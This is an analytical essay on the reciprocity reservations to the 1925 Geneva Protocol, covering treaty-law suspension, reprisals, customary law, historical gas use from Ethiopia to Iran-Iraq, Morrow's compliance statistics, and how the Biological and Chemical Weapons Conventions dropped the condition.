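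Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months for objections. A country under gas attack could presumably invoke the exception for special urgency. The article also lets a state give notice late, in answer to a complaint that it has broken the treaty. During the suspension, Article 72 bars either side from obstructing the treaty's return to operation.

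Zanders reads the Protocol as a contract that lapses on breach. This goes further than Article 60, which gives the victim of a breach a right to suspend the treaty but doesn't end it automatically. A principle of reciprocity that SIPRI describes gives Zanders some support. It lets parties without reservations infringe a rule to the extent that their enemy has infringed it, though considerations of humanity and proportion limit the response. Neither Article 60 nor this principle matches the French reservation, which releases France automatically and completely, without notice.

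In Bunn's view, only the words about allies made the French paragraph a true reservation. That view depends on ordinary treaty law already covering an attack on France itself, an assumption that two other parts of Article 60 complicate.

The first, Article 60(2)(c), applies to treaties under which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any party other than the violator may then suspend the treaty with respect to itself, even if the breach did not specially affect it. SIPRI gives disarmament treaties as the most obvious example. Suppose four states agree to destroy a weapon and one secretly keeps its stock. The other three are now exposed, and suspending the treaty only toward the violator would be useless, because a state that has a weapon has it in relation to every country. Each of the three may therefore stop disarming altogether, although this also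 affects the other two that complied.

A ban on use is easier to apply separately to each enemy, because an army can use gas against one and still refrain from using it against another. The case for releasing all parties from the ban is therefore weaker. SIPRI accepted that a serious violation of a weapons ban could change the position of all the other parties, but doubted that this paragraph would fit the Protocol. One difficulty is that the French reservation can take effect when a state outside the Protocol uses gas, and a state can't commit a material breach of a treaty it never joined.

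The other difficulty is Article 60(5), which excludes provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in humanitarian treaties, in particular bans on reprisals against protected people, from the rules on suspension. The exception makes sense for a rule against killing prisoners, who should not lose their protection because their government broke the treaty. If it also covers the gas ban, a state can't suspend the Protocol even when its troops are attacked with gas. The French reservation would then give France a right it would not have under ordinary treaty law, even in the case where Bunn thought the reservation added nothing.

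SIPRI considered this reading arguable, citing a 1971 resolution by the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, that counted bans on particular weapons among the humanitarian rules of armed conflict. But a distinction Kolb draws when discussing reservations in the Lieber Institute article suggests the opposite. Kolb separates rules that protect people under an enemy's control, known as Geneva law, from rules on the conduct of hostilities, known as Hague law. Despite its name, the Geneva Protocol belongs mostly to Hague law, since it limits what armies may use in combat. It is therefore doubtful that the exception applies, at least for soldiers in the field, although gas can also spread to civilians and the text doesn't settle the question.

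### The limits on reprisals

A state that can't suspend the Protocol may still be able to answer gas with gas as a reprisal. The legal directorate of the Swiss foreign ministry set out conditions for this in a note of 15 December 1988, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces. Like O'Brien's rules, the note allows reprisals only as a last resort and requires them to be proportionate, but it adds a requirement of humanity.

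The Swiss lawyers also required a reprisal to be in kind, and they read this narrowly. A state whose enemy has used chemical herbicides may not, in principle, reply with chemicals that act on people, even irritants. Under the French reservation, by contrast, an enemy's use of herbicides would release France from the whole ban, if the Protocol covers herbicides.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions also restrict the possible targets of reprisals. Articles that Buergenthal cites forbid reprisals against prisoners of war and against civilians in an enemy's hands.

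It is less certain whether a state may carry out a reprisal for an attack on another state. SIPRI discusses a treatise by the international lawyer Wengler, who argued that the right of reprisal no longer belongs strictly to the victim. He saw a trend toward letting any state respond when the broken rule is one that all states have an interest in upholding. Elsewhere he wrote more cautiously that the victim must take the initiative, after which its allies may join in. SIPRI observed that in an alliance between a strong state and a weak one, it may be hard to tell which took the initiative. Even in Wengler's wider view, the target is the state that broke the rule, whereas the French reservation also allows a response against that state's allies.

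### When custom forbids first use

Customary law can make both conditions largely irrelevant. Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, a reservation changes only the legal effect of a treaty's provisions, so it doesn't alter an obligation that comes from custom. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can become binding as custom on states outside the treaty. Under Article 43, a state that suspends a treaty must still follow any rule in it that binds the state independently of the treaty.

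In the table, the Protocol creates no obligation between the Soviet Union and Japan, because Japan is not a party and the Soviet Union's reservation excludes obligations toward non-parties. If customary law comes to forbid every state from using gas first, the two states will owe each other that restraint anyway. The membership condition will still be valid, and the Protocol still won't bind the Soviet Union toward Japan, but the condition will no longer leave the Soviet Union free to use gas first against Japan.

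Customary law had also already limited the effect of the general participation clause. Bunn notes that the judges at Nuremberg after the Second World War held that all civilised nations had recognised the Hague rules on land warfare by 1939. The rules therefore applied as custom, regardless of whether the clause prevented the convention itself from applying.

It is disputed how early customary law banned gas. The Swiss note treats the Protocol as declaring an existing custom, and cites the Hague ban on poison, the Versailles treaty and the Washington treaty as evidence. According to Zanders, General de Marinis of Italy told the military committee in Geneva in 1925 that international law contained no provision against using gas. Colonel Lohner of Switzerland disagreed, and asked the conference to recognise that the ban was already binding, at least for chemical warfare. De Marinis probably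 had the better case, since the Versailles ban on making gas applied only to Germany and the Washington treaty was not in force.

The evidence from later decades is much stronger. *Fiftieth Anniversary of the Geneva Protocol* (1975), an article in the Red Cross's journal, reports that many governments and legal writers had concluded that the Protocol codified customary law. Zanders reports that most countries and scholars now hold that it binds even states that have not joined. His reading of the Protocol as a contract therefore fits the 1925 text better than today's law.

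France was slower to accept this. It abstained on the 1966 United Nations resolution that Bunn considered decisive. Its delegate said it was difficult to demand that states follow the principles of a treaty they had not ratified. Both positions were consistent with France's own membership condition.

The effect of custom on the conduct condition depends on how the customary rule is stated. If the rule only forbids using gas first, it places no restriction on an army once its enemy has used gas, whereas a rule that forbids gas altogether, except in reprisal, also restricts how the army may reply. The Swiss lawyers took the second view, concluding that the Protocol and custom both forbid first use and allow second use only as a reprisal in kind. They recognised that a reservation formally goes further, because it releases a state from the Protocol itself. But custom would still bind that state,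 so they called the practical distinction "a fragile one". SIPRI reached much the same result, holding that custom turns the freedom given by the reservation into a right of reprisal.

This also changes the outcome of Bunn's example, in which Japan's use of gas in China frees France to use gas on Germany. The reservation would still suspend the Protocol between France and Germany. But if custom also bound France, it would forbid France to use gas on German troops, because Germany had done nothing to justify a reprisal. Bunn accepted that custom had made the membership condition meaningless, but he thought the conduct condition was probably as important as when France wrote it. His argument against the membership condition seems to apply to most of the conduct condition too.

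The reservations still have some effect where the treaty bans more than customary law does. A state that believed the Protocol covered tear gas, but that customary law did not, could still rely on its membership condition to use tear gas against an outsider. SIPRI thought this unlikely, but governments disagreed about how much customary law banned. In 1969 the General Assembly declared that the generally recognised rules of international law forbade the use in war of all toxic chemical agents, including those that act only on plants. Buergenthal points out that the vote was 80 to 3 with 36 abstentions, and that most NATO members voted against or abstained.

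The United States held that the Protocol did not ban tear gas or herbicides, and that customary law banned exactly the same weapons as the Protocol. A release from the Protocol under the reservation Washington proposed in 1970 would therefore have left the country under the same restrictions. SIPRI concluded that this part of the reservation "seems entirely pointless".

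## What happened when the gas ban was tested in war

Italy, Japan and Iraq used poison gas against parties to the Geneva Protocol between 1935 and 1988, while the main European powers fought the Second World War without using it on each other's armies. Of the three countries that used gas, only Iraq had a reservation, and it did not excuse Iraq's attacks because Iran had not used gas first. Whether the victim had its own gas seems to have mattered more than whether either side had made a reservation.

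### Italy in Ethiopia

Italy joined the Protocol in 1928. Ethiopia joined in September 1935, about two weeks before Italian troops invaded on 3 October. Neither country appears to have made a reservation, according to Grip and Hart's *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (2009).

Italy does not seem to have used gas in the first weeks. In December the Ethiopians launched an offensive that cut some Italian supply lines, and Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley. They then used mustard gas, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs, first in bombs and later as a spray. It injured Ethiopian soldiers badly because they wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals. An American intelligence bulletin later counted 4,336 mustard bombs. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties to chemical weapons,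 though Grip and Hart doubt that accurate numbers will ever be established.

Ethiopia did not retaliate with gas. Most of its soldiers carried traditional weapons, especially spears, and Italy controlled the air. Emperor Haile Selassie and the foreign minister protested repeatedly to the League of Nations, and in April 1936 the government sent it a dated list of the places Italy had gassed. The League did not intervene. It decided by consensus, and its strongest members, Britain and France, saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. A French-style reservation would have left Ethiopia legally free to retaliate, but this would not have helped it.

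Italy argued that the Protocol did not forbid using gas to retaliate for war crimes. It accused the Ethiopians of attacking non-combatants and of using dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body. Both armies committed atrocities. But even the French reservation would not have supported Italy's argument, because the Protocol does not prohibit bullets. The Swiss lawyers' rule that a reprisal must be in kind would also exclude it.

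The dates also weaken Italy's claim that it used gas in response to the enemy's methods of war. *Force versus law* (1998), an article in the Red Cross's journal, lists the grounds Mussolini gave for using gas during the war. On 27 October 1935 he cited the need to overcome enemy resistance as a last resort, and on 16 December he cited "supreme reasons of defence". He did not cite the enemy's methods until 28 December, six days after the first gas attack that Ethiopia listed. The article calls the justification "a pure lie", because Italy had considered chemical warfare since it first began preparing for the invasion.

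### Japan in China

China was a party without a reservation. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so the treaty bound neither country toward the other. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, James Morrow (2009) dates Japan's first use of gas to 18 July 1937, near the start of their war, and notes that China lacked chemical weapons to match Japan's.

China turned to the United States, an ally that might be able to retaliate. In June 1942, according to Bunn, the Chinese pressed President Roosevelt to respond to reports of Japanese gas attacks. Roosevelt threatened "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if Japan persisted against China or any other American ally. He did not mention the Protocol, which the United States had not joined either.

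In 1944 Japan told the United States through neutral diplomats that it had not used gas in the current conflict, which was false, and that it would not use any in future, on the supposition that Allied troops also abstained. Though outside the Protocol, Japan had in effect made its restraint conditional on its enemies' conduct. Japanese internal records give three reasons for the decision: the law forbade gas, Japan's stockpile was much smaller than the American one, and the home islands were exposed to retaliation. The legal reason is hard to credit on its own, because Japan had shown no sign of feeling bound by the law while its main victim was China, and by 1944 it faced an enemy with far more gas.

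Staying out of the Protocol did not fully protect Japan from prosecution after the war. The indictment before the Tokyo tribunal included a charge of using gas in China, citing the 1899 Hague declaration and the Versailles treaty, but the judgment did not address it. In December 1949 a Soviet military court at Khabarovsk convicted Japanese defendants of waging germ warfare against Mongolia in 1939 and China in 1940–42. According to a British military manual, the court must have relied on customary law.

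### Europe in the Second World War

At the start of the war Britain and France reaffirmed that they would abide by the Protocol if Germany did the same. Germany answered that it would observe the Protocol's prohibitions during the war, and Italy exchanged pledges too. Britain made the same offer to Japan, which replied evasively.

All four European governments were already parties, Britain and France with both conditions and Germany and Italy without reservations, so the pledges created no new obligation. They probably mattered because each government heard from its enemy, at the start of this war, that the ban still applied.

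Roosevelt, who had already threatened Japan over China, made the main American promise in June 1943. He declared that the United States would "under no circumstances" use such weapons unless its enemies used them first, and promised "full and swift retaliation in kind" against any that did. The promise depended on how enemies behaved, but it was not part of a treaty, and Roosevelt again did not mention the Protocol.

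None of these governments used gas against another in Europe. Read literally, the words about allies in the British and Soviet reservations allowed both countries to use gas against Germany after Japan's gas attacks in China, but neither did.

Major Frederic Brown examined the reasons for this restraint in his 1968 book, *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints*, which Bunn summarises. Brown had read many of the British government's internal papers. Britain apparently considered using gas if all other weapons failed to stop a German invasion. That would have been first use, which its reservation did not allow. Brown thought that the Protocol and the revulsion behind it restrained Britain, but that fear of German retaliation was the main deterrent.

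Germany also considered using gas. Brown found that fear of retaliation held it back, along with an early abhorrence of gas among important military and civilian leaders and a lack of readiness. That abhorrence and the Versailles ban on German gas both contributed to the lack of readiness.

Brown concluded that legal restraints had been "moderately effective, but in an unanticipated sense". The conferences and treaties of the 1920s and 1930s drew public attention, and that of leaders, to chemical warfare. Even soldiers came to dislike it, and armies neglected the training and equipment it needed. A treaty ban, however imperfect, gave them a ready excuse for not preparing. In Brown's account, the law worked mainly by strengthening other restraints, and few leaders seem to have held back simply because a treaty required it.

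Others have given the law more credit. O'Brien, whose rules on reprisals Bunn cites, thought it remarkable that no belligerent had used gas in the war, even those outside the Protocol, though this overlooks Japan's gas attacks in China. Soviet diplomats argued that the Protocol had contributed greatly to restraint. One of them, Roshchin, said in 1968 that the Allies had based their warnings on the Protocol and that these warnings had influenced Germany. Roosevelt's statements do not fit the claim that the warnings were based on the Protocol. Officially, the United States gave considerable weight to Roosevelt's 1943 threat. Major Joseph Kelly, an American military lawyer, gave the law the least weight, arguing that only public opinion and fear of retaliation were effective restraints.

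The evidence from Europe can't really distinguish between these views, because the law and the fear of retaliation both encouraged restraint. American conduct in the Pacific is more informative. After Germany's defeat, American officials considered using gas on Japanese forces to end the war quickly. Fear of retaliation should have been weak, because Japan had a small gas stockpile and exposed cities. The United States was also not a party to the Protocol. Yet the joint chiefs of staff never recommended gas to the president. Bunn thinks that military men's distaste for gas probably played a major role, and that Roosevelt's public promise would have been a further obstacle.

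The United States made a similar decision in Korea. Some American commanders asked for authority to use gas, which might have helped drive enemy troops out of entrenched positions. The United States did not use it, even though it was better prepared for gas warfare than North Korea or China. These two decisions suggest that deterrence does not fully explain American restraint. They are weaker evidence of the Protocol's own effect than of a dislike of gas that the Protocol both expressed and encouraged.

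### Iraq against Iran

Iran joined the Protocol in 1929 without a reservation. Iraq joined in 1931 with both of the French conditions, according to the treaty history that NTI hosts. Iraq was therefore bound toward Iran, a fellow party, unless Iran or its allies broke the ban.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within two months Iran accused it of using chemical weapons. The first attack in Morrow's data dates from October 1983, by which time Iran had driven the Iraqi army back across the border and carried the war into Iraq. Iraqi forces used mainly mustard gas, delivered by aircraft and artillery, to halt Iranian attacks. The Iraqi government publicly denied using chemical weapons. One Iraqi general swore that he had never seen such weapons, but said he would not hesitate to use them to finish off the enemy if allowed.

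According to Morrow, Iran also used chemical weapons later in the war, on a much smaller scale. If so, the Protocol probably allowed this even though Iran had made no reservation, because by Bunn's reasoning about silence, Iran could rely on Iraq's. Customary law would still have limited Iran to a proportionate reprisal. Iraq's reservation thus helped only Iran, by giving it an argument for retaliating.

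The prospect of retaliation did not stop Iraq from using gas. The delay before Iran's reply suggests that Iraq, which was losing ground, expected gas to help it more than Iranian retaliation would hurt it.

| War | First to use gas | Its position under the Protocol | The victim's position | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | Party, no reservation | Party, no reservation | Protested to the League |
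| Japan and China, from 1937 | Japan | Signed, not a party | Party, no reservation | Asked the United States to issue a warning |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Iraq and Iran, 1980–88 | Iraq | Party, both conditions | Party, no reservation | Accused Iraq publicly; later used gas, by Morrow's account |

### Morrow's statistical study

A handful of wars can't show whether treaties generally change what armies do. Morrow tried to answer this question with data on twentieth-century wars between states, first in the *American Political Science Review* article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and then at greater length in the 2009 book draft.

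Morrow and Jo (2006) describe the dataset in *Compliance with the Laws of War*. It covers nine issues, including chemical and biological weapons, the treatment of prisoners and the bombing of cities. Each observation records how one side in a war behaved toward one enemy on one issue, so Iraq's use of gas on Iran and Iran's use of gas on Iraq are separate observations. The researchers scored how serious and how frequent the violations were. Morrow then sorted the results into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. Of 947 observations, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance.

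Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90 per cent of cases the two sides were no more than one level apart. But each side's conduct affects the other's, which makes it easy to exaggerate how strongly one responds to the other. Morrow corrected for this with a statistical technique called an instrumental variable, and controlled for the issue, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war.

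In the raw figures, states complied fully only slightly more often when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty (42 per cent of cases) than when they had not (39 per cent). With the controls in place, Morrow found that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity, meaning that each side's conduct follows the other's more closely. When both sides had ratified, a state's response to its enemy's violations was between about a quarter stronger and more than two and a half times as strong, depending on which states had ratified in the comparison case and on the type of government. Joint ratification also made full compliance somewhat more likely. A state's own ratification was associated with better conduct only if the state was a democracy.

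Compliance was worst in wars where only one side had ratified, the situation China faced with Japan. Morrow concluded that one-sided restraint is not a good thing. That supports governments that want their rivals to join a treaty before they accept its limits. But states that refuse to ratify may already intend to break the rule, in which case they would have behaved badly whatever the other side had signed. Morrow thinks that Japan's refusal to ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war foreshadowed its mistreatment of them.

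Morrow also tested whether reservations were linked to violations. Non-democracies with reservations committed slightly more violations than those without, while among democracies there was no significant difference. He suggests that a reservation by a non-democracy signals that the state does not intend to comply fully. Iraq fits this pattern, but the test covers every kind of reservation to every treaty in the data, so it reveals little about reciprocity reservations.

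Chemical and biological weapons had the best compliance record of any issue. Of the 102 pairs of enemies Morrow counted, neither side violated the ban in 79, only one side did in 14, and both did in 9. He attributes this record to central control. Any armed soldier can kill a prisoner, but soldiers can't use gas unless their commanders issue it. A gas attack is therefore rarely the unauthorised act of a few men, so it is a clearer signal of an enemy's intentions than most violations.

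Violations of the gas ban were less likely to be mutual than violations on any other issue. Both sides broke the ban in 39 per cent of the pairs where at least one did, compared with 78 per cent for prisoners of war and 90 per cent for the treatment of civilians. Morrow observes that gas use tends to be one-sided. The reason isn't clear from the figures, but the cases of Ethiopia and China suggest that attackers tend to use gas on enemies that can't retaliate in kind.

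The good record on gas may overstate the treaty's effect. The researchers recorded full compliance if they found no report of gas in a war, and they assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons. Many of the 79 clean pairs may therefore be wars in which neither side had any gas or thought of using it.

One of the comparisons Morrow uses to argue that joint ratification discourages first violations is also weaker than it looks. It covers chemical weapons, armistices, aerial bombing and conduct at sea, which he groups as issues on which ordinary soldiers have little scope to break the rules on their own. Neither side committed violations in 57 per cent of the pairs where both had ratified, against 37 per cent where neither had. But no treaty on aerial bombing has ever been in force, so all 80 bombing pairs count as unratified, and violations were common among them. Without them, neither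 side committed violations in 24 of the remaining 39 unratified pairs, or 62 per cent, which is slightly higher than the figure for joint ratification. Morrow's main analysis controls for the issue and still finds some deterrent effect, but he describes it as not strong.

Morrow acknowledges a more basic limit of the study. When both sides comply, the data can't show whether each feared the other's response or would have held back anyway. Brown faced the same question in Europe, and more observations don't settle it. In *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, Allison and Herzog (2019) make a similar objection to other researchers who had concluded that a strong norm against use best explains the decline of gas warfare. They argue that problems with the data and with the treatment of other explanations leave the question open.

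### Keeping gas ready

A state released from the ban by a conduct condition can reply with gas only if it has some. This mattered to American policy in 1942, when the State Department, fearing that Japan would use gas, proposed declaring that the United States would follow the Protocol if others did. Secretary of War Stimson objected and urged that the government "keep our mouths shut". According to Bunn, he was apparently worried about whether the country was ready to retaliate. Roosevelt made his general statement in 1943, when the country was better prepared.

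A government that relies on a conduct condition has to make gas, store it and train troops to use it, even though it hopes nobody will. The Protocol allowed this, but the practice is risky as well as expensive. A stock kept for retaliation can also be used for a first attack, which the United States discussed in 1945 and Britain considered in case of invasion. A rival that sees or suspects the weapons can't tell whether their owner will keep a promise not to use them first, so it has a reason to build a stock too.

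Preparing to retaliate also undermines the restraint that Brown described. In his account, the ban helped partly because officers neglected gas and were unprepared to fight with it, but a credible threat of retaliation requires officers who take gas seriously and units that have practised with it. Germany was unprepared partly because the Versailles treaty banned it from producing gas, regardless of what other states did.

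The case for keeping chemical weapons is that states without them fared badly. Ethiopia and China had no means of deterring their attackers, and the League gave Ethiopia no effective help. A government that had watched those wars could reasonably have concluded that giving up its gas would be dangerous as long as its neighbours kept theirs. The conduct condition made it lawful to keep the gas, but this didn't help countries too poor to have a chemical arsenal unless a stronger ally was willing to threaten retaliation for them.

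### False and disputed accusations

Enemies in a war are also unlikely to agree on the facts that a conduct condition depends on. Examples include the unverified germ-warfare charges in Korea and Italy's excuse for gassing Ethiopians. Even when governments agree about what happened, they can disagree about whether it broke the rule.

The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, arguing that cylinders were not projectiles. France claimed that the tear gas in its projectiles was neither asphyxiating nor harmful in the declaration's sense, and Germany defended one of its own gas projectiles by saying that it also scattered shrapnel. Britain and France responded with gas cylinders of their own once they could make them. According to Morrow, France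 was the first to break the explicit ban on gas shells, in February 1916. By then both sides were using gas routinely, and each could claim that the other had started it.

The dispute over tear gas and herbicides became a practical matter in Vietnam, where American forces used both. According to the NTI treaty history, Hungary charged at the United Nations in 1966 that this use violated the Protocol. An enemy with a French-style reservation could have made the same charge to claim that it was no longer bound by the Protocol.

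Even large-scale use can be hard to establish during a war. In Ethiopia, foreign medical staff described the gas and the wounds it caused, but their Italian captors sometimes made them sign statements that the accusations were false. The International Committee of the Red Cross had reports from its own delegates but kept silent. Its president explained in July 1936 that "we did not know the truth", according to *Force versus law*. Italy officially admitted using chemical weapons only in 1996. But in Yemen in 1967, Red Cross staff gathered substantial evidence that one side was using gas, and the committee publicly condemned the attacks twice.

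Some accusations are also probably wrong. According to one report, Italy used chlorine in southern Ethiopia in October 1935, two months before the attacks in the Takkaze valley, but Grip and Hart note that the report has since been judged unreliable. A state with a French-style reservation could have relied on such a report to begin using gas, and so become the first to use it while believing it was retaliating.

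Outside experts first documented Iraqi chemical attacks in March 1984, more than three years after Iran's first accusation and about five months after the earliest attack in Morrow's data. If Iran had retaliated in 1980, it would have acted on a charge that no outsider had confirmed, but waiting for the experts would have left its soldiers exposed to gas for months without a reply.

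## Later treaties that removed the condition

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban making and holding biological and chemical weapons, and each party accepts the ban whatever other states do. The change came partly because attitudes to these weapons had hardened since 1925, and partly because of what the newer treaties prohibit. A reciprocity reservation is much harder to attach to a promise not to possess a weapon than to a promise not to use it, because a government that wants to be able to retaliate with gas has to keep some.

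### Use has a target and possession does not

An army chooses a target every time it fires a gas shell, which is why the French reservation could work state by state.

Suppose instead that states A and B have joined a treaty that bans possessing gas, C has stayed out, and A attached a membership condition. A has promised B to hold no gas but remains free to hold it against C. Gas shells that threaten C can also threaten B, so A can't use that freedom without breaking its promise to B.

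If member A disarms although outsider C has not, the condition has no effect. If A keeps its gas because C has not disarmed, even though fellow member B has given up its own, one outsider has undone the treaty between two members, as under a general participation clause, and B has a good reason to rearm.

A conduct condition works slightly better. Negotiators could agree that every party may rearm once inspectors find one party with the weapon. That rule is coherent, but it frees the parties from their obligations to one another as well as to the violator. It also leaves them slower to respond than release from a ban on use, which lets a state reply with shells it already has. After a ban on possession, a state must first make the gas, fill the shells and train the troops, perhaps while the enemy is attacking. The chemist who told the 1925 conference that factories could switch to war gases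 almost overnight was talking about the chemicals, which are only part of an arsenal.

One compromise would let members keep a small reserve until every capable rival had joined. But a reserve large enough to deter an outsider would also worry other members, and members that had never made gas would have to accept that others kept it. Inspection would also be harder, because inspectors would have to count all the shells and trust the total, whereas under a complete ban any gas shell they find after the destruction deadline is a violation.

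Possession also leaves less evidence than use, because a hidden stock may leave no trace outside the building that holds it. A gas attack leaves casualties and witnesses, though governments may still dispute what happened, as they did over Ethiopia.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Each party to the 1972 convention undertakes in Article I "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins (poisons that living things make) in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II gave the parties nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use.

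Zanders contrasts this wording with the Geneva Protocol's pledge between parties. Each party to the later conventions commits itself separately and stays bound regardless of what other parties or non-parties do.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use, but it bans use in effect because a state can't use a germ weapon without first acquiring one. Article VIII preserves states' existing obligations under the Geneva Protocol. A party with a French-style reservation to the Protocol therefore still had, on paper, the right to answer a germ attack in kind, even though it had given up the right to possess germ weapons.

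The convention has no article on reservations, so the general rule applies that a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation that let a state keep germ weapons as long as a rival had them would almost certainly fail that test.

The negotiators did include one condition about rivals, but it applied only to the convention's entry into force. Under Article XIV, the convention could take effect only after twenty-two governments had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, so none of the three would be bound before the other two. After it took effect in March 1975, its parties remained bound even though France and China did not join until 1984.

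A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council. If the Council decides that a violation has exposed a party to danger, the other parties must provide or support assistance if the endangered state asks for it. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, which weakens both the complaint and assistance procedures. A party can also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the convention have jeopardised its supreme interests.

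The convention created no inspectors. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. This is the strongest evidence against an unconditional promise that nobody checks, but a conduct condition may not have helped. For most of those years the United States had suspicions but no proof, so it could have claimed a release only by relying on a disputed accusation. When proof came, the United States did not restart its own programme, probably because it had other means of deterrence and had never relied much on germ weapons.

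Governments were still trying to fill the gap fifty years later. The United Nations press release *First Committee Sends Six Texts on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, on votes in late 2024, describes a working group set up in 2022 that was considering new measures, possibly including legally binding ones. One idea was an international agency for biological security. The European Union's delegate thought it premature to endorse any one solution.

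### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article I of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly bans use. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to engage in military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do these things. The ban on preparations rules out the training that a credible threat of retaliation requires.

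Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to the convention's articles. States may attach reservations to the annexes, which list the chemicals and set out the detailed inspection rules, but only if the reservations are compatible with the convention's purpose.

The convention also settled much of the argument about tear gas. It allows police to use riot control agents, but Article I, paragraph 5 bans their use "as a method of warfare". The United States had defended such use as lawful under the Protocol, but a party to the convention can't do so. If a party does use them this way, that doesn't release its enemy from the convention.

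The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any sixty-five states had ratified it, so no single government could hold it up, as one could with the germ-weapons treaty. A state could therefore be bound before its main rival. The convention came into force on 29 April 1997. The United States and China had ratified it four days earlier. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, did not ratify until November and was not bound until December, so the United States was under an absolute ban on chemical weapons for about seven months before Russia was.

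The convention replaces retaliation in kind with inspection, assistance and the right to leave. Parties declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to watch the destruction and to visit parts of the civilian chemical industry. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of an inspection may still have had some effect, but because the procedure was never tried in that time, it is weak evidence that rivals can find each other's hidden weapons.

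Under Article X, a party that believes someone has used chemical weapons against it, or is threatening to, can ask for help. The head of the organisation must open an investigation within twenty-four hours and send the council a report within seventy-two, though the investigators can get more time. The council then meets within a day and has another day to decide, by simple majority, whether to send further assistance. In the 1980s, by contrast, Iran waited years for outside experts to document Iraqi gas attacks.

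According to Zanders, the Geneva Protocol provided the legal basis for a separate mechanism, set up in 1987 during the Iran–Iraq War, that lets the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. The mechanism also covers biological weapons, for which there is still no equivalent of the OPCW.

Masks, antidotes and decontamination equipment are a modest substitute for a threat of retaliation, but an attacker gains much less by using gas against troops who have them. Mustard gas did terrible harm in Ethiopia because the soldiers had no protection. Equipment that arrives after the first attack is too late for its victims, so the promise of equipment is worth most to a state that has already prepared.

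The convention does not restrict other kinds of retaliation. A party attacked with nerve gas may not reply with nerve gas, but it may still bomb the airfield the attack came from, within the ordinary laws of war. A country with a strong air force therefore gives up little. A weaker country gives up more in principle, although in practice Ethiopia and China had no gas to reply with even when the law restricted them less.

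A party can withdraw on ninety days' notice, on the same ground of extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. Withdrawal releases the state from its obligations to every other party, including those that have complied, so it is much broader than the release in the French reservation. Under Article XVI, a state that leaves the convention is still bound by its other legal duties, particularly those under the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol's ban would therefore be conditional for that state only if it had kept a reservation.

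### How the United States gave up retaliation in kind

President Ford ratified both the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention on 22 January 1975. The United States kept the right under the Protocol to use gas against an enemy that broke the ban, but under the Convention it gave up biological weapons regardless of what other states did.

In papers prepared for the Senate in 1970, the U.S. Department of State read the Geneva Protocol's phrase "bacteriological methods" broadly, to cover all biological methods of warfare and all toxins, however produced. This ruled out the argument that the United States could retaliate with a laboratory-made toxin because it was a chemical.

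The Protocol treats gas and germs alike, so the difference between the two policies came from a judgment about the weapons rather than from the law. A government that sees no military use for a weapon loses nothing by promising never to have it, so it doesn't need the condition. In 1975 the United States still had a large stock of chemical weapons and wanted to be able to threaten to use them.

By the 1990s the argument had moved to whether the threat of retaliation in kind was worth keeping. According to a case for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, printed in the Congressional Record and available from GovInfo, the opponents' alternative relied on that threat, export controls and unilateral U.S. punishments. The document called this "a recipe for broader proliferation extending well beyond chemical weapons" and argued that chemical weapons had spread in recent decades while that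 approach was being tried. It also claimed that the treaty had wide support among American industry, the military and nonproliferation experts.

This was advocacy, and the spread of chemical weapons had other causes. But the argument is right about a problem with the Geneva reservations. A state that keeps gas in case its rival uses some gives every other state the same justification. If the United States needed gas because the Soviet Union had it, a small country with a hostile neighbour could make at least as good a case. Fifty countries with conditional promises would mean up to fifty lawful arsenals and many more chances for somebody to use one.

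Opponents also objected, with good reason, that the treaty would disarm honest governments first, because inspectors can find a declared stockpile much more easily than a hidden one. But the United States did not need gas to punish a country that used it. A country without strong conventional forces or powerful allies could not have punished a gas attack without gas, so other states can learn only so much from the American decision.

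The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023. Since then it has had no weapons with which to exercise its reserved right to retaliate with gas.

### What became of the Geneva reservations

A state that joined both conventions but kept its Geneva reservation held a right under one treaty that another forbade it to exercise. Some governments removed this contradiction by withdrawing their reservations. Ireland did so early, with effect from 10 February 1972, two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, according to a notice in the United Nations Treaty Series. France, whose wording many others had copied, withdrew its own in 1996.

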